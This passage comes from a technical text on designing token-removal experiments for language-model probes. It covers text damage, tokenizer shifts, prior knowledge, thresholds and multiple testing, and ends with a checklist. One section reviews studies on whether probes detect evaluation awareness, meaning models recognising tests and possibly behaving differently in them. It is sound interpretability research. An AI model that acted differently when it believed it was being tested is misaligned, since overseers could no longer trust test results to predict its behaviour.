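Basu and Chakraborty judged each set of words by how often it did better than 50 random sets of the same size, and counted a win rate above 55% as positive evidence. When attention weights supplied the ranking, switching between deletion and replacement changed the verdict in 5 of 28 combinations of model and task. In the worst case, the win rate was 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement for a Llama 3.2 model judging how two sentences were logically related. Most differences were much smaller, with a median of 1.7 percentage points on short texts. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, probably because deleting four-fifths of a review leaves badly damaged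 text.

A leave-one-out test removes only one token at a time, so damage to the text should affect it less than it affects keep-only tests and searches for the smallest deletion set. If damage lowers the score, single tokens and small groups fail keep-only tests that they would otherwise pass, which makes M and K too low. D is also too low, because a deletion set may seem to work when it has only damaged the text. All three counts then understate the redundancy.

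Removing random parts of an input shows how much of a score drop comes from the damage that any removal causes. Basu and Chakraborty compared their approach, which includes this control, with an older measure that records only how far the score falls without the supposedly important parts. The two disagreed in 53 of 120 tests on models' written reasoning. In 49 of those, the older measure gave the more favourable verdict even though removing random parts had lowered the score about as much.

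In the cooking sentence, removing all four nouns lowered the score from 4.0 to 0.3. Suppose the experimenter instead removed the four function words ("the" three times and "and" once). If the score fell to 3.2, damage might account for about 0.8 of the 3.7-point drop. If it fell to 0.5, the experimenter would learn almost nothing about the nouns. Nouns unrelated to cooking would be a closer match than function words. The experimenter could add some in a neutral clause, such as "while the driver parked the van by the bridge".

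Replacing a word instead of deleting it can also make the input unnatural. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces each removed word with a mask token and claims that this introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts. Basu and Chakraborty report that masks produce degenerate outputs in left-to-right models, and use them only with models like BERT. Their position seems more plausible, since most left-to-right models, unlike BERT, were not trained on mask tokens.

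*LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model fill each gap with fluent text and keeps every other word unchanged. As with input marginalization, the most likely replacement for a cooking word may be another cooking word. Basu and Chakraborty exclude replacement words that would reveal the correct label. An experimenter could also exclude cooking words.

### Shifted positions, new word splits and missing filler words

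Deleting text can also change how the tokenizer splits what remains. For example, a tokenizer might split "re-sign" in "agreed to re-sign the contract" into "re", "-" and "sign". If the experimenter deletes the hyphen from the text and runs the tokenizer again, the verb becomes "resign", probably a single token with nearly the opposite meaning. If the experimenter instead deletes the hyphen from the list of tokens, "re" and "sign" stay separate, but the tokenizer might never produce that pair from ordinary text.

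Such differences can affect the model even when the text looks identical to a reader. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, found that splitting the same string into different tokens can change a model's internal computations. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes models that were supposed to substitute a different word but produced the same text from different tokens. Blocking the tokens responsible reduced these "phantom edits" to about 0–5% of cases. Neither result shows how often an ordinary deletion causes this problem, and Baser and colleagues deliberately chose unusual splits. An experimenter can easily check for it by comparing the token lists before and after each removal and discarding any run in which a neighbouring word's tokens have changed.

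Blocking attention to the removed token avoids both this problem and the shift in positions that deletion causes. If deletion is the only option, the experimenter can delete a neutral word with the same number of tokens from about the same place and see how much the score changes.

Removing words that carry little information about the topic can also hurt a model's performance. Razzhigaev and colleagues removed articles, punctuation or *stop words* (common function words) from the input of four models. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k, in which the relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. In a further condition, they asked GPT-4o to remove only the stop words and punctuation whose loss would not change the meaning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

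| Test and model | Full text | No articles | No punctuation | No stop words | Neither stop words nor punctuation | GPT-4o's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 38.6 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 37.7 |
| MMLU, Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| MMLU, Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.5 | 41.9 | 36.5 | 35.1 | 40.3 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 35.6 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
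| BABILong, Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 38.6 | 37.7 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
| BABILong, Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 36.8 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| BABILong, Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 38.9 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| BABILong, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 34.8 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 30.8 |

Removing stop words lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 8.6 percentage points. Removing articles had a smaller effect, and in one case accuracy didn't fall. Razzhigaev and colleagues attribute the losses to models gathering context at filler tokens. In a separate test, they trained a system to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's activations. It worked best for articles, other determiners and punctuation, and worst for nouns.

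That explanation may be right, but the removal results don't establish it. Text without function words is ungrammatical, and words like "in" and "on" can be part of the facts a question asks about. None of the conditions removes an equal number of other tokens for comparison. In two of the eight rows, GPT-4o's selective removal also did more harm than removing every stop word and punctuation mark, which suggests that chance or editing mistakes contributed to the losses.

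If a probe detects the topic of cooking, any of these mechanisms could make "the" look like supporting evidence. Adding the same function words to texts on other subjects would help to rule this out, since real evidence for cooking should raise the probe's score in those texts too.

### Words that the model can infer or already knows

The opposite error is to see survival and conclude that the remaining words state the missing information. Take this sentence:

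> She flew to Paris and climbed the Eiffel Tower.

Suppose a probe detects that a text is set in Paris, and the text also mentions the Eiffel Tower. The probe's score may stay high after the word "Paris" is removed, because the model learned in training where the tower is. M, K and D would correctly describe how the model responds to this text, but they would make the text itself seem more redundant than it is, since the remaining words never name the city.

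A model can also infer a missing word from the words before it. Left-to-right models predict the next token at every position, so in "The Moon orbits the Earth", the activation at the second "the" may already contain information about Earth. If the experimenter removes "Earth", later positions can still use that prediction.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, from July 2026, tested how prior knowledge affects context attribution by controlling what models had learned. The researchers trained LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B further on a collection of documents. They asked the models 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, each with six passages, three from that collection. They used four attribution methods to score the passages before and after the extra training.

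Three of the methods use the probability of the model's response, and their scores fell after training, although the passages were the same. Scores from the fourth, which uses the model's hidden states, changed only slightly. This is mildly encouraging for experiments on representations, but that method differs from a probe in other ways. The rankings of the passages also changed. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the original and retrained models was only 0.34 to 0.56.

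The scores also did little better than chance at identifying which passages contained information the model had learned in training. Accuracy was close to 50%, the level expected by chance, and no method exceeded 52%. This isn't surprising, because the test included only questions that the retrained model could answer without any passages, so removing either kind of passage might have had little effect. The result still supports the main point that a low removal score can't distinguish a fact the model already knew from an irrelevant passage.

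A better part of the design measures how much accuracy the passages add to what the model can do without them. For the highest-ranked passages, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* defines

utility = (accuracy with only these passages − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

removal impact = (accuracy with all − accuracy without these passages) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

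For Qwen3-32B before the extra training, one method's top three passages had a utility of 1.00 and a removal impact of 0.44. These three passages alone provided the full benefit of all six, but removing them eliminated less than half of that benefit. The other three must have contained much of the same information, or enough for the model to work it out. The model's ability to answer without any passages doesn't explain the result, because the calculation subtracts its accuracy in that condition.

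An experimenter can check a probe by measuring its score after removing every tested token. This shows whether the score is high regardless of the text, but it doesn't show whether a remaining word such as "Eiffel" activates knowledge from training. Using invented names can prevent this. In "She flew to Velmar and climbed the Orsten Tower", nothing in the training data connects the city to the tower, so a probe for Velmar should fail when the word "Velmar" is removed, unless another sentence connects them.

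### Probes that read something else

Even a clean removal experiment can measure how much of the input supports the wrong property. Research on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, shows how this happens. If models recognise tests and behave differently in them, test results may not predict how they behave elsewhere. Three papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether probes can detect this awareness.

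*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, March 2026) argues that the usual probes for evaluation awareness mainly detect the layout of a prompt. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from messages that users had sent to a chatbot. The two sets had similar lengths but differed in layout as well as purpose. Another language model then rewrote the user messages as benchmark questions, such as multiple-choice questions with four options, and the probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluation. When the rewrites were more formal but kept the free-form layout, the probe classified about 0% as evaluation.

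Devbunova trained a second probe on examples of all four combinations of purpose and layout. The table shows the percentage of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

| Prompt | First probe | Second probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark question | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening line of a dialogue from a benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User message | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User message rewritten as a benchmark question | 94.5 | 7.2 |

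The second probe had an easier task because its training data included prompts from all four sources, and it may have learned to recognise those sources. An opening line of dialogue contains little to identify it as a test, yet the probe classified every such line as one. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the first probe followed layout, but weaker evidence that the second detects evaluation.

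*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, June 2026) reported a probe that seemed much more robust. Rewriting prompts lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at recognising tests from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUC of at least 0.98. However, the rewrites behind these probe results only added text to the original prompt. One put formatting instructions for the answer after it, and two others put a statement before it that the model was being tested. The original prompt stayed intact, along with any clues in its wording or layout.

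AUC could also miss a large change, because it depends only on how the scores rank against each other. If the added text raised every score equally, all the ordinary prompts could cross the threshold for "evaluation" while the AUC stayed the same.

Nayan and colleagues also tested probes for ten Gemma models on Devbunova's four kinds of prompt. The AUC was 0.63 to 0.75 at each model's best layer, but only 0.46 to 0.60 when averaged over layers. The best-layer results suggest a modest signal beyond layout, though picking the best of 25 or more layers will produce some high values by chance.

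*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026) avoided the difference in layout by building its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The probe was then tested on distinguishing MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real chatbot messages. At the best layer, its AUC was above 0.7 in all six models, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

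The matched pairs make it unlikely that the probe learned to rely on layout. But MASK prompts and chatbot messages differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge, and a direction found from matched pairs might still respond to those differences. The result therefore shows that the probe generalises to a new benchmark, but not that it would still work after Devbunova's change of layout.

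The three sets of results are compatible because each study changed something different. Devbunova changed the layout, Nayan and colleagues mostly added text around an unchanged prompt, and Heidari and colleagues switched to a new benchmark. A good next test would be to build a probe from matched pairs, fix the layer in advance, and measure the probe's scores on prompts with the layout changed in both directions.

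All three papers rewrite or compare whole prompts rather than removing single tokens, so they can't show how many tokens support the probe's score. The closest thing to a removal was a clean-up of Devbunova's rewritten prompts, some of which accidentally contained answers. After the clean-up, the share of multiple-choice prompts that the probe classified as evaluation rose from 55–70% to about 94–95%.

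A removal experiment on such a probe could give a precise but misleading count. If any one of the labels A, B, C and D is enough to keep the score above the threshold, the experimenter might report that the text contains four sufficient cues for evaluation awareness, when the labels only support a representation of multiple-choice layout. A cooking probe trained on recipes could similarly respond to numbered instructions. Devbunova's design suggests testing the probe, as a control, on recipes, stories about cooking, instructions for assembling furniture, and stories about something else. If the probe responds to the furniture instructions but not the cooking stories, removal experiments that use it do not measure a representation of cooking.

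### Threshold, readout position, unit and number of tests

Seemingly minor choices, such as which tokens a probe is read at, can reverse a result. Heidari and colleagues usually read their probe at the last token. For Nemotron3-49B, this gave an AUC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to 0.5 in the later ones. When they averaged the probe's score over all tokens, the AUC in the middle layers was about 0.3, which means the probe could still separate the two kinds of prompt there, but in the wrong direction.

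The threshold didn't transfer either. They had set it on two other benchmarks by maximising

(share of test prompts identified) + (share of ordinary prompts identified) − 1

With the averaged score, this threshold gave below-chance accuracy on MASK because the calibration benchmarks lay on the opposite side of the ordinary prompts. A threshold that works for cooking recipes could fail on restaurant reviews, so the calibration texts should resemble the texts under study. Using several thresholds helps reveal results that depend on one cutoff, but it won't fix a saturated score.

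The unit of removal affects both the counts and the meaning of the text. *TabSHAP* (2026) gives the example of "Age: 50". Removing only the "5" leaves "Age: 0", which changes the claim instead of removing it, so the method removes each piece of information as a whole. But larger units can group redundant words together and lower the count. If a text has five astronomy words that each suffice, spread over two sentences, D is 5 when the unit is a word and 2 when it is a sentence, so D can't be interpreted without knowing the unit.

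Long searches also find things by chance. Suppose that 1% of irrelevant fragments pass the threshold. A keep-only test on each of 500 irrelevant tokens would then produce about five passes and suggest that M is 5. Deletion sets have the same problem. There are 66 pairs among the 12 removable tokens of the cooking sentence. If removing an irrelevant pair had a 1% chance of pushing the score below the threshold, and the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be

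1 − 0.99⁶⁶ ≈ 0.48

Real pairs overlap, so the figure is approximate. But an experimenter who reports the smallest set found is picking the most favourable of many results, and should retest that set with another removal method.

Comparing each removal with random ones gives a p-value, and Basu and Chakraborty calculate it as

p = (1 + number of random removals with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of random removals)

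With 50 random removals, the p-value can't be lower than 1/51, or about 0.02, which may be too high when there are many words to test. Basu and Chakraborty use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 10%. If only one of 12 words has a real effect, its p-value generally has to be at most 0.10/12, or 0.0083. A p-value that low requires at least 119 random removals. A short sentence doesn't contain that many single tokens, so most of them would have to come from similar texts.

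### A checklist for removal experiments

Before running the experiment, the experimenter should fix the layer, the readout position and the unit of removal, using texts that won't appear in the final results. The following checks then cover most of the failures above:

- **Random removals.** For each word or group of interest, remove at least 100 random groups of the same size. Use more if there are many words to test.
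- **Matched-word removals.** Remove words unrelated to the topic that have the same part of speech, a similar position and the same number of tokens. A topic word counts as evidence only if removing it has a clearly larger effect.
- **Two ways to remove.** Block attention to the tokens in one run and replace them with neutral words in another. If the representation survives only one of these, report the result as undecided.
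- **Paraphrases.** Repeat the experiment on several versions of the text with the same content and different wording. *LIME-LLM* warns that a free paraphrase can change syntax, tone and vocabulary together, so this checks the overall conclusion and can't isolate the effect of one word.
- **Texts without the property.** Run the same removals on them, and include texts that share the layout or style of the probe's training examples. If they often pass, raise the threshold or train a better probe.
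- **Several thresholds.** Try cutoffs that 95%, 99% and 99.9% of those texts fall below, and give M, K and D for each, along with the raw scores.
- **A keep-only test.** Run one on each supposedly sufficient word or group, and check that the text fails with every tested token removed.
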